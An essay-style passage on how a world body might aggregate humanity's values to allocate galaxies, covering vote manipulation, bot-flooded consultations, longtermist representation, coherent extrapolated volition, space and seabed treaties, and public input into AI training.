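Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that social choice theorists have focused too much on dishonest voting. Baum sorts manipulations by whether they affect standing, measurement or aggregation, and by whether they happen when people design the procedure or while it runs. The table gives a historical case for each type.

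| | In the design | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | *Admit only allies.* American parties have taken positions on statehood for Alaska, Hawaii and the District of Columbia that matched their own interests | *Kill or frighten away rivals.* The Ku Klux Klan used violence to stop Black Americans from voting |
| Measurement | *Ask loaded questions.* In 1938 the Nazis asked Austrians to approve annexation and Hitler's list of candidates in one question, with a large circle for yes and a small one for no | *Force rivals to change their values.* Canada's residential schools separated Indigenous children from their families and cultures |
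| Aggregation | *Draw districts that favour one side.* In 1812 the party of Elbridge Gerry, governor of Massachusetts, won 29 of 40 state senate seats with fewer votes than its opponents | None, because Baum classes tampering with the count as a change to the design |

A procedure that counts everyone now alive rewards past conquerors, because killing people can reduce support for their values long afterwards. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other populations do. Without the genocides against them, more people would hold such views today, and N might have more than 25 supporters in every hundred.

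It could also encourage future killing. Baum imagines a country that builds an AI system to follow the values of all living people. A rival could then kill that country's population so that the system would follow the rival's values. The world body could weaken this motive by recording people's views early and still counting the views of anyone killed before the vote.

Some attempts to change people's values are desirable, since voters should hear arguments and learn about the options. Baum asks how to tell good influence from bad, and offers three tests. The first is whether society has already allowed or banned the method through collective procedures, as most societies have banned murder. The second is whether the method makes standing, measurement or aggregation better or worse. The third is whether the method is wrong under an independent ethical theory. If only living adults have standing,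 killing opponents passes the second test, because the dead have no claim to be counted. In a dictatorship whose laws didn't come from any collective choice, it would fail only the third.

Baum concludes that a society can't use its combined values to set the standard for acceptable persuasion, because that standard helps to determine what those values are. A vote on which kinds of persuasion to allow would have the same problem, since somebody has already influenced the voters.

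Voters' own values can settle some cases, though. If a false rumour persuades someone to support W, and she would withdraw her support on learning the truth, the rumour was an illegitimate influence by her own standards. This test works badly for indoctrination, because someone raised to believe that W is sacred may still endorse her upbringing after learning exactly how it worked. For such cases, the body would need a standard that doesn't come from the vote.

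### Fake participants

In 2023 the British government held a public consultation on smoking and vaping. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), officials identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76 per cent, as coming from bots. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that 79.6 per cent supported restrictions on disposable vapes once the bots were excluded, whereas 81.3 per cent would have appeared to oppose them if every response had been counted.

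These bots were easy to catch. Almost all answered just three questions, none wrote comments, and many identical responses arrived in quick succession from a few internet addresses. Nobody has identified the sender, and the study doesn't show that AI was involved. Language models could now give each fake participant a different, plausible opinion, which would remove most of these clues.

Messages sent in the names of real people are harder to judge. In June 2025 the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles area voted on fees for gas heaters. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that opponents had sent more than 20,000 messages through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered campaigning platform. Most of the authority's agenda items attract fewer than ten comments, according to Canary Media's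 *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. Staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, but only five replied, of whom two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them.

The board rejected the fees by 7 votes to 5. Insiders thought the messages had almost certainly influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, and almost 40 local governments opposed the plan. It is unclear how the campaign used AI. CleanTechnica's *Advocates call for investigation into AI campaign that used residents' identities* (2026) reports that campaigners want an inquiry into the use of names without consent. That differs from a resident knowingly sending a letter that software helped to write, since the letter still expresses her opinion.

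A manipulator can sometimes inflate a count without inventing fake people. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the US government's site for comments on proposed rules, could claim to speak for up to 999,999 people. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this and raised the count for one proposal from 310 to more than a million by the next day. The press had reported about 500,000 comments on a proposal about research grants, when the site had published fewer than 165,000. A maintenance order for one aircraft model still shows 656,575 comments received and four published.

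Inflated counts do less harm when officials look for new arguments instead of adding up supporters. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, note that American law doesn't require agencies to consider the number of comments. The world body could ignore the number of submissions when it collects ideas for the ballot, since a good idea is just as useful if a bot sends it, but it can't ignore numbers in the vote itself, where they decide the result.

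### Bought votes and collusion

Real voters can sell their votes. If the body divides about 20 billion galaxies in proportion to the votes of about eight billion people, each ballot controls two and a half galaxies. A buyer who paid $10 a ballot would get galaxies for $4 each. Many people would sell at that price, because one ballot has almost no effect on anything the seller will live to see.

A secret ballot makes vote buying harder because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. But a long ballot can reveal who cast it. If there are ten options, a buyer can tell each seller to put the buyer's preferred option first and rank the other nine in an order assigned only to that seller. There are 362,880 possible orders, so the buyer can look for each seller's order if the body publishes the full rankings. Publishing only totals prevents this, but then outsiders can't recount the vote.

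Voters can also trade votes without money, and under quadratic voting they gain votes by doing so. Suppose two people have 10 credits each and care about different questions. Alone, each can cast √10 ≈ 3.2 votes on their own question. If both spend 5 credits on each question, together they cast 2√5 ≈ 4.5 votes on each. A hundred people with a hundred different questions who split their credits evenly could cast ten times as many votes on each question as one of them could alone.

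The rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied are also vulnerable to this. Two minorities that each badly want one region can both gain by voting for each other's project, even though neither could gain by lying on its own.

### Identity checks, random selection and audits

Identity checks stop bots and people who vote twice, but not people who sell their genuine votes. A government that issues identity documents can also invent citizens or refuse papers to its opponents. Hundreds of millions of people have no official documents. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that "every barrier that keeps bots out also makes it harder for real people", as Bot Mutiny reports. The body should also check identities before the vote, because the Los Angeles authority received five replies afterwards and learned very little from them.

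Organisers can also ask participants to declare their interests, though this helps only if people answer truthfully. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* reports that 51 per cent of those who answered a question on restricting vape flavours opposed restrictions, compared with 65 per cent of those with links to the tobacco industry.

Random selection makes mass submissions pointless, since volunteers can't add themselves to the sample. But it makes bribery cheaper, because a buyer who learns the names of 1,000 selected voters needs to pay only 501 of them for a majority. False names on the register would also have the same chance of selection as real ones. A small sample can also be wrong by chance. If 40 per cent of humanity put W first and 35 per cent put C first, C would still lead in about 3 per cent of random samples of 1,000 people.

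Audits can catch false counts if outsiders have the data. Marcum and Haddad found suspicious totals by comparing the number of comments received with the number published. In the British case, the health department refused to release the data researchers needed to check which responses came from bots, so the researchers had to rely on the department's judgment. But even a perfect audit shows only that the count matches the ballots. It can't detect ballots cast under threat, because they look the same as any others.

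### Will people lie about their convictions?

Someone who votes to express a moral belief may not want to misstate it, even if lying would help her side. Most voters also know too little about other people's ballots to lie well, as the risk to W's supporters under Borda shows. In the California quadratic voting experiment, many participants concentrated their votes more than was good for them, which suggests that even people who try to vote strategically often do it badly.

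However, moral conviction can also be a reason to lie. Someone who believes settling other galaxies would be a catastrophe may regard a false ranking as a small wrong by comparison. The temptation is strongest for people with linear values. If a ballot has one chance in a billion of deciding the use of 20 billion galaxies, a well-chosen lie is worth 20 galaxies on average to a total utilitarian, but at most a billionth of what she wants to someone who would be nearly satisfied with one galaxy.

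Movements can also do the calculations for their members and tell them how to vote. This coordination matters more than the total amount of lying. If every side lied equally, some of the effects might cancel out, but a rule that rewards lying gives extra influence to well-organised groups with few scruples about it. Six disciplined voters in a hundred were enough to change the Borda result.

The laboratory experiment that compared averages with medians suggests that the choice of rule affects how honestly people vote. But its participants weren't voting on their deepest convictions, so the world body would need its own evidence. It could hold a trial vote and separately ask a random sample of voters for their honest rankings, in an anonymous survey with no effect on the result. If the survey answers differed widely from the votes, the body would have good reason to choose a rule that gives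 voters less incentive to lie, such as a phantom median, even if that rule were somewhat less efficient.

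## Decisions that bind the distant future

Even an honest vote would leave out nearly everyone it affected, because they don't exist yet. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) cites estimates of the expected number of future people. The lower estimates are around 10¹⁴, or about 10,000 for each person now alive. The highest, which allow for digital minds and the settlement of other stars, reach 10⁴⁵.

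The body can't base its decision just on a prediction of what these people will want, because the decision affects how many of them there will be and what they value. If it chooses W, the settlers will probably raise their children to approve of settlement. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) predicts that most future beings will be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences. A population designed to like an allocation would endorse it in every later vote, so its approval would be weak evidence that the original decision was right.

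Later generations also can't reverse every option. They could not make a settled galaxy untouched again, though they could still settle one that their ancestors had left alone. Forethought describes *lock-in* as a moment after which the long-run outcome for some feature of the world is much less uncertain. Rulers have rarely achieved this, because they die and their successors want other things. But a government with advanced AI could train a system to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and army, and store copies in many places. The government could periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same aims. Countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, including one that divided up the galaxies.

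### No dictatorship of the present or the future

Suppose welfare is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. One plan gives people 100 units a year for a century and 1 unit a year forever after. Another gives them 60 units a year forever. Economists usually compare such plans by discounting later years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, with weights that add up to one, the first century has a total weight of 1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 0.992, so the first plan scores about 99 and the second 60.

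In *What Is Sustainable Development?*, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky calls this a *dictatorship of the present*. Whenever a discounted sum ranks one plan above another, there is some date after which nothing that happens can change the order. In this example, that date comes after only 26 years. Even if the first plan gave everyone 0 from then on and the second gave them 100, the first would still score higher.

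Ranking plans by their long-run average has the opposite fault. The second plan would win by 60 to 1, and would still win if it left everyone at 0 for the first million years. Chichilnisky calls this a *dictatorship of the future*. Her two axioms rule out both kinds of dictatorship, and a criterion that satisfies them is

(1 − θ) Σₜ λₜuₜ + θu*,

where uₜ is welfare in year t, the discount weights λₜ are positive and add up to one, and u* is the level at which welfare settles in the long run. The number θ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Chichilnisky proved that, under two technical conditions, every complete criterion that responds to each generation's welfare and satisfies both axioms has essentially this form. (Streams that never settle need a more general long-run term.)

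If θ is one half, the first plan scores about 50 and the second 60, so the order reverses. It reverses whenever θ is above about 0.4, but the axioms don't determine θ. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, suggest reading θ as the probability that extinction never happens. On that reading, even a 0.4 chance is a very optimistic forecast. Their main argument assumes that extinction is certain to happen eventually, which would make θ zero.

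The same argument removes most of the case for discounting. Chichilnisky and her two co-authors think the only good reason to count a later life for less is that it may never start. If the risk of extinction is below about 0.9 per cent a year, and nothing else justifies discounting, the second plan wins without a long-run term.

Another weakness of the long-run term is that it doesn't depend on when welfare reaches its final level. Chichilnisky showed that for a renewable resource, such as a forest, a best plan exists only if the discount rate falls towards zero over time. At a constant rate, planners could always raise the score by overusing the forest for another year and promising to restore it later.

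A bigger problem is that the world body's members disagree about what to measure. When the number of people depends on the decision, Chichilnisky and colleagues add up everyone's welfare and assign zero welfare to anyone who never exists. This is close to W's criterion, so N's supporters would not accept it as neutral. The two axioms are more useful for testing any procedure. The body is ignoring the distant future if no change to what happens after the next century could alter its choice.

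### Representing people who don't exist

Most ombudsman offices for future generations rely on advocacy instead of binding powers, according to Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*. They can investigate and criticise a decision, but usually can't stop it. This limit matters more for the launch of settlement ships than for a pension reform, which a later parliament can amend.

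Reserved seats would give future people real votes, cast by trustees. Suppose 20 trustees join the hundred voters, and the option with the most first choices wins. By voting together, the trustees could decide the result, making C win with 55 votes, N with 45 or W with 60. If future people instead had proxy votes in proportion to their numbers, and there were 10,000 of them for each living person, whoever cast those votes would decide the result regardless of how living people voted.

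It is also unclear how trustees should vote. Averchenkova and colleagues assume that future people will need food, water and clean air, and will value security and self-determination. But they expect future people to disagree among themselves, as people do now. Trustees therefore have better grounds for protecting future people's freedom to choose than for choosing W, C or N on their behalf. The body could give trustees only a veto over irreversible allocations, though N would benefit from every veto.

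Another approach is to ask voters to imagine being future people. Averchenkova and colleagues cite experiments in which participants who deliberated as an imagined future generation were more likely to support long-term, transformative policies. But nobody can check whether real future people would agree with the participants.

A more elaborate proposal covers all *potential stakeholders*, meaning every morally relevant being that would exist in at least one possible future. Living voters first estimate what share of the stakeholders would favour each option. They imagine a lottery in which one stakeholder, drawn at random, decides alone. Finally, they estimate what share would prefer each option to this lottery, and the body chooses the option with the largest share.

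This method favours compromise. In the earlier example of drawing one ballot, every voter would have done better with a hybrid use than with the draw, but the draw could never select it. If the stakeholders were divided in the same way, all of them would prefer the hybrid to the lottery, while only 40 per cent would prefer W to the lottery, so the body would choose the hybrid.

It is difficult to decide who counts as a stakeholder. If W would create a trillion times as many people as C or N, nearly all potential stakeholders would exist only under W. Most of them would presumably want to exist, so W would win because of its size. The body could count only people who will exist whatever it decides, but that would exclude almost everyone who might live in the galaxies. The proposal lets each voter choose how much weight to give each stakeholder, so supporters of W and N would continue their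 dispute by choosing different weights.

### What existing institutions have achieved

Averchenkova and colleagues report that fewer than ten national constitutions mentioned future generations before the late 1960s, but more than half did by 2021. Wales went further than most countries with a 2015 law that requires its public bodies to work towards sustainable development. According to the OECD, the Welsh commissioner's mandate is to advise these bodies and to review and assess their work. In *Meeting the Needs of Future Generations, Part 2*, a United Nations University podcast released in December 2026, the commissioner, Derek Walker, discussed why the law's results had been mixed after eleven years and warned that many institutions for future generations are under threat. The British think tank FDSD notes that Israel has already closed its own.

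In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. They had contested every sentence for months, according to the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024). The declaration only "takes note" of a proposal for a special envoy. In October the UN announced that the secretary-general would appoint one, with the appointment expected "quite soon", according to United Nations University's *Coming soon*.

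A year later, more than 70 organisations and 150 individuals signed an open letter asking for the appointment. Officials have completed the envoy's terms of reference and budget proposals, which were due by the end of July 2025. But the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, a page that tracks the commitment, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and continuing reforms. SOIF, which campaigns for the post, says donors are willing to fund it and that the declaration has led to action in more than 100 countries. This may be true, but new committees and debates aren't evidence that governments have made different decisions.

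*Governing for the End of the Month* (Chalali, 2026) argues that elections, tight budgets and crises push governments towards short-term choices. The delay in appointing the envoy fits this pattern, since a shortage of money held up an office meant to defend the distant future. The world body should therefore not rely on an adviser whom the current generation can stop funding. An office with its own endowment and a veto over irreversible allocations would be harder to ignore, but existing institutions offer little evidence about how well it would work.

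### Bargaining before and after great wealth

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of getting all of it. This is true for people who value each additional unit less, as in the earlier formula v(r) = r/(r + k), where k is the quantity that brings someone halfway to full satisfaction.

| Total resources | Value of a certain 80 per cent | Value of an 80 per cent chance of everything |
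|---|---|---|
| A hundredth of k | 0.0079 | 0.0079 |
| 100 times k | 0.99 | 0.79 |

The certain share is hardly better than the gamble when resources are scarce but much better when they are plentiful. Someone who values resources linearly is indifferent between the two in both cases.

Once one side controls the wealth, avoiding a gamble is no longer a reason for it to share. The best time to bargain is therefore when people expect great wealth but don't yet know who will control it. That period may be short. Forethought thinks space settlement will probably start only a few years after people realise that it is coming on a wide scale.

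Early bargains have disadvantages too. People who are poor today might sell their claims to distant galaxies very cheaply, and everyone would be deciding with little knowledge. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks we should assume that we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. The body could agree early on the size of each group's share and let each group decide later how to use it. This would preserve the incentive to share without requiring anyone to know yet what galaxies are best for.

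### Leases and expiry dates

Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, and that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Forethought similarly recommends that major new laws and institutions end unless people reauthorise them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a successful precedent. Its founders began with interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the new agreements took effect four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

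Expiry dates on allocations work less well for galaxies. A ship to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take at least 2.5 million years. A law with a 19-year limit would come up for renewal more than 130,000 times before the ship arrived, and nobody on Earth could enforce any changes on the crew. The body allocating resources could reclaim a nearby asteroid after a lease, but reclaiming an inhabited galaxy would mean evicting everyone who lived there. Temporary allocations are therefore best for uses that people can stop without great harm.

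A strong group could also use leased resources to build up its power and then refuse to leave when the lease ended. Even if it left, the resources might go to whoever reached them first, unless the law returned them to common ownership. The body should therefore start with small leases that no group could use to dominate the others.

### Repeated votes that compensate losers

If the body allocates one region at a time to the group with the most first-choice votes, W's 40 supporters could win every region. A credit system would give the other groups a turn. Before each vote, each group receives credits equal to its number of supporters. The group with the most credits wins the region and loses 100 credits. The table shows each group's credits at each of the first three votes.

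| Vote | W | C | N | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 35 | 25 | W |
| Second | −20 | 70 | 50 | C |
| Third | 20 | 5 | 75 | N |

After 20 equally valuable regions have been allocated, W has won eight, C seven and N five, exactly in proportion to their support. Unlike a single division, allocating regions in sequence lets later voters change their minds about the regions that are left. If support for N grew from 25 to 50 per cent, N would earn credits twice as fast.

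But the first winner can also change the electorate. If W's supporters filled the first region with a trillion like-minded people who each earned a credit, W would win almost every later vote. The body could fix the rate at which each group earns credits, but then real changes of mind would not count. It would do better to postpone large-scale settlement until the last vote, or at least to prevent a winner from gaining credits through the people it creates. Otherwise the losers of the early votes might never be compensated, especially if the first winner had become strong enough to ignore later votes.

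### Holding resources back

The body could also allocate very little at first. Even 1 per cent of the reachable galaxies would be more than enough for people to whom extra resources quickly become less valuable. Later generations could allocate the rest with more knowledge, perhaps after the long worldwide reflection that some philosophers propose. N would win almost everywhere in the meantime, but later voters could reverse that.

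Delaying decisions about how to use space is dangerous if others claim its resources in the meantime. Forethought points out that the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without a war. Forethought thinks it reasonably likely that, by default, whoever seizes resources in space first will keep them. It suggests banning such claims or making them conditional on international approval. The rules could take effect only when needed, for example once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the Earth's.

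Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely someone is to break the rules. Suppose a decision today would achieve 60 per cent of the possible value and a later, wiser one would achieve 80 per cent, but a seizure in the meantime would leave only 5 per cent. If p is the probability of a seizure, waiting is better when

80(1 − p) + 5p > 60,

which means when p is below about 27 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the body should not postpone its decision without also banning claims. A pause that only law-abiding countries observed would increase p and give the galaxies to whoever ignored it.

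A ban also needs an enforcer, and an enforcer strong enough to stop every seizure might be able to take everything for itself. Countries could share control of enforcement, or use a treaty enforced by AI systems that all of them could inspect. If the treaty had a fixed expiry date, the strongest country could wait until then to seize resources. The ban on taking resources without collective approval should therefore be much harder to repeal than any allocation made under it. The ban would leave nearly everything to N for as long as the groups failed to agree, so the treaty should also set dates on which the body must vote again.

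## Proposals and trials at global scale

A treaty can stop people from seizing galaxies and set dates for later votes, but it doesn't determine how the galaxies should be used. Most proposals for deciding that call for predicting what humanity would choose, waiting until people know more, or giving the resources away and letting the new owners decide, rather than voting on criteria.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

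*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI system should do what humanity would want if people were better informed and had thought longer. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for this sense of wanting.

The system would use models of everyone's minds to predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had developed further together. It would act only where these predicted wishes agreed strongly enough. Nobody would vote, though the designers would have to decide how the system made its predictions.

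A predicted wish counts for less if it is hard to predict, if it contradicts itself, or if the person would find it hard to understand today. Strength matters as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about, especially if preventing it rules out only a narrow range of futures.

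Under these rules, preventing worlds full of torture would require fairly little support. N's supporters would need much more, because they want to rule out every future in which people settle other galaxies. W's supporters would also need a lot, because they want to steer humanity towards one particular kind of future.

The main objection is that people's wishes may not converge, however well informed they become. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, replies that the system should act where wishes agree and leave everything else alone. For example, nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, even if they never agreed about pizza toppings. This reply works well for pizza, since each person can order their own, but less well for galaxies, because N's supporters object to what other people do with theirs.

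The system's conclusions would also be hard to check. If it predicted that a supporter of N would favour W after enough thought, she could not easily tell whether it was right. As safeguards, Yudkowsky proposes that the system give less weight to wishes that people would find hard to understand, and that it stop or call a programmer when its predictions become too uncertain. According to Arbital, the proposal is too difficult for anyone's first attempt at building such a powerful system.

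In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in bargaining that starts from a lottery for absolute power. Suppose 99 per cent of people would create a paradise worth 1 to everyone, and 1 per cent would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. For the majority, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

An empty universe is worth 0 to them, which is slightly better. The 1 per cent could therefore demand all the resources in return for not creating a hell, even if they sincerely wanted one and were not making a threat. The moral parliament described earlier uses a similar lottery to encourage compromise, so it has the same weakness.

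### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill suggest that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, discussing what the future is for, while avoiding irreversible decisions. This *long reflection* relies on actual debate between people rather than a machine's predictions. Later generations would make the decision, and they could examine and reject any step that led to it. They might reach broad agreement, or just understand better why they disagree.

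Critics such as the economist Robin Hanson object that holding back change for so long would take a very strong world government, which might refuse to give up power when the reflection ended. Supporters can reply that the pause needs to cover only irreversible steps, such as claiming other star systems, while ordinary life goes on. This narrower pause would still need an enforcer, but a much less intrusive one.

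Waiting loses little, even though the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. Ord estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of what people could ever affect. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, that is about four a year, or 4,000 in a thousand years. Even a total utilitarian should accept that loss for a slightly better decision. The larger risks of waiting are that somebody breaks the ban, or that whoever controls schools and media during the reflection also controls its conclusion.

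### Inheritance Day

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann's *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* discusses a 1986 proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler. On a chosen "Inheritance Day", everyone alive would receive an equal, permanent and tradable share of all unclaimed resources in space. This would happen only once, and people would provide for their descendants out of their own shares. Owners would not have to agree on a criterion, because each could apply their own.

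Peterson and her co-authors want people to have something to trade once machines make human labour nearly worthless. Distributing unclaimed galaxies would avoid the opposition provoked by taking wealth from its present owners. They also argue against the traditional rule of giving land to whoever occupies it first, because rivals waste resources racing to claim it. Even a small part of space would be a large inheritance. They cite the investor Jaan Tallinn's estimate that a single galaxy would provide about 50 star systems for every person alive.

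One objection is that hardly anyone knows how to manage such property, so many people would soon lose it or sell it for very little. Peterson and colleagues therefore propose releasing a small part immediately and holding the rest in trust, as rich parents do for young heirs. They cite as a precedent Poland's privatisation of state companies, in which 27 million people received vouchers for shares in professionally managed funds.

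These proposals do not settle how to define an equal share. A nearby star is worth more to most people than a distant one, but how much more depends on their values. Two people can use "I cut, you choose", in which one divides the resources and the other picks a part. Fair methods for many people exist but are much more complicated.

The choice of date also matters. A child born the day after it would depend on relatives for a share, and announcing it years ahead would reward people for having children before then. Finally, a supporter of N could leave her own galaxies untouched but couldn't stop her neighbours from settling theirs.

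### Auctions

An auction can show how much people value different regions. If the body sold galaxies for money and divided the proceeds equally, everyone would gain something, but today's rich would decide what most of the galaxies were used for. In 1981, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin described a fairer version in which shipwreck survivors each receive the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on an uninhabited island. The auction ends when nobody would prefer someone else's purchases to their own.

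Suppose A and B, who traded near galaxies for distant ones in an earlier example, have 100 tokens each. If the nearest 1 per cent of the galaxies costs 100 tokens and the rest costs another 100, A buys the near ones and B buys the others. Neither envies the other. The result is the same as in their trade, but nobody had to define equal shares of space beforehand, because "equal" here means equal buying power.

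The main weakness is that people can bid only for what they already know they want, and future people and animals have no tokens. The body could respond by auctioning a few regions at a time and reserving tokens for later generations. N's supporters would have to buy every galaxy they wanted to protect. If all galaxies cost the same, 25 voters out of 100 could afford a quarter of them, as in a proportional division.

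### Different regions for different values

*Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) proposes dividing space between two uses. Humans and other life from Earth would keep the Earth and some region around it. People would use the rest of the reachable cosmos for *radical optimisation*, which means rearranging matter to produce as much as possible of some moral value. The proposal leaves open where to draw the boundary, which value to pursue outside it and how people should live inside it.

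The argument for this division, like the earlier one for letting total utilitarians have everything outside the Milky Way, is that each side gives up very little. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested a version in which everything outside the Milky Way becomes "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

Some optimisers would object to making the Earth an exception. They might say that refusing to let something better replace humanity would just be favouritism towards our own species. Baum and Owe agree that such favouritism is wrong, but they also see value in preserving what exists, and the Earth seems the place most worth preserving. They call the case for their proposal strong but not definitive.

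Preservationists object that natural processes have value even on lifeless worlds. Baum and Owe reply that turning the Earth into a dead planet would be almost unthinkable, so turning dead planets into something like the Earth seems clearly good. But N's supporters could consistently condemn both changes, because they value people leaving a place alone. The proposal also doesn't settle disputes between optimisers, who would still have to choose a criterion for nearly all the resources.

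A related idea, the *stratified utopia*, arranges many regions in shells around the Earth. Familiar human life would continue at the centre, without atrocities such as factory farming. Further out there would be people who live for centuries, then people with mechanical bodies, then simulated worlds. The most distant galaxies would go to whatever some abstract moral theory ranks highest. Like the trade between A and B, this arrangement gives each kind of resource to the people who value it most.

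This arrangement doesn't suit people who find each other's ideal world horrifying. Someone who sees wild nature as a mass of suffering will object to preserving it anywhere. Supporters can reply that such a person usually cares about the total amount of suffering, and so would care much more about the distant galaxies than about one planet. That may be true of many utilitarians, but not of someone who thinks torture must never happen anywhere. Consent is also a problem. Hiding the outer shells from people at the centre might protect their way of life, but then they could not agree to the arrangement or choose to leave.

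### Treaties on space and the seabed

States have already made binding agreements about resources that no country owns.

| | Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Moon Agreement (1979) | International Seabed Authority (1994) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 110 states, including all the major space powers | Fewer than 20 states, none of them a major space power | About 170, but not the United States |
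| What it covers | All of outer space | The Moon and the rest of the solar system, except the Earth | Minerals under about half of the ocean floor |
| Who decides | No governing body. Amendments bind only the states that accept them | No governing body until mining is about to become feasible | An assembly with one vote per member, and a council of 36 |
| Sharing of benefits | Use must benefit all countries | "Equitable sharing", with special attention to poor countries and to those that did the exploring | "Equitable sharing", with special attention to poor countries |

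None of these agreements contains a formula for dividing the benefits. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming territory in space, but governments disagree about whether people may own what they extract there. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens ownership of minerals they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. Owning everything people could extract from a galaxy would amount to owning the galaxy. Any party can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

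The Seabed Authority is the closest existing model for the world body, because it can grant or refuse rights to a shared resource. Its council reserves four seats for major consumers of the minerals, four for major investors in seabed mining and four for major exporters. The other 24 go to developing countries with special interests and to the world's regions. If members can't reach consensus on an important question, they need a two-thirds majority. Even then, a majority of any voting bloc can stop the decision, so three of the four investors can block something that the other 33 members support.

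The rule works the other way for mining plans that the Authority's technical commission recommends. These go ahead unless two-thirds of the council, including a majority in every bloc, vote to reject them. This favours development, whereas most supermajority rules protect the status quo. If the world body copied this rule, N's supporters would find it very hard to save a galaxy.

The Authority also uses a form of "I cut, you choose". Under its basic system, a mining applicant marks out two areas of equal estimated value, and the Authority reserves one of them for developing countries or for a mining company of its own. By 2025 it had approved no commercial mining, so it had no profits to share.

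States have been less willing to share when they seemed likely to lose something by it. The original seabed rules, agreed in 1982, would have limited production and made companies transfer technology to poorer countries. Rich countries objected, and a 1994 agreement removed both requirements. The United States still did not join, and in April 2025 its president ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters.

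The law of the sea contains one definite formula. A state that extracts resources from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must share part of the output with other countries. It pays nothing for the first five years, 1 per cent in the sixth, and one percentage point more each year until the rate reaches 7 per cent. States have accepted a fixed obligation to share, but it leaves the producer with at least 93 per cent. A few treaties suggest that the world body should agree on its formula before anyone expects to profit, though they can't show what governments would do with galaxies.

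### Public values in AI systems

Companies have run the only large trials in which pooled public values directly shaped a powerful technology. In a 2023 trial called Collective Constitutional AI, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on principles for a chatbot. The trial used Polis, a website that groups participants by how they vote and finds statements supported across the groups. Anthropic then trained one model on the resulting principles and compared it with a model trained on the company's own list.

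About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's model showed less bias than the other model on tests covering nine social characteristics, and did about as well in language and mathematics. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate.

However, the method left out principles that divided the public. It excluded one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support across the groups. Like the bridging-based ranking described earlier, the method could find common ground but not resolve a conflict.

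Later exercises included more people, but their effects were usually less direct. In 2022, Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries together online to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two later Meta forums on generative AI each included more than 1,000 people. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to test ways of collecting public input. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people to rank chatbot answers to contentious questions, compared their rankings with its written rules for its models, and changed some of the rules.

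Also in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries what they hoped AI would do. But a small internal team, with a few outside experts and input from the model, wrote the new constitution that the company published in January 2026. Landemore concludes that companies have the tools to consult the public and lack only the will. In each of these exercises, the company could choose whether to follow the public's views.

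### The voting rule inside AI training

Companies also combine people's values outside consultations, when they train chatbots. They show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A *reward model* learns from these choices to score answers, and the company then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Halpern and colleagues show that this process works much like the Borda count.

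Let r(y) be the score of answer y. The usual reward model predicts that people will prefer y to z with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

If there is enough data and the model can give each answer any score, training stops when each answer's predicted average success against the others matches its actual average. A higher score always means higher predicted success, so the model ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative.

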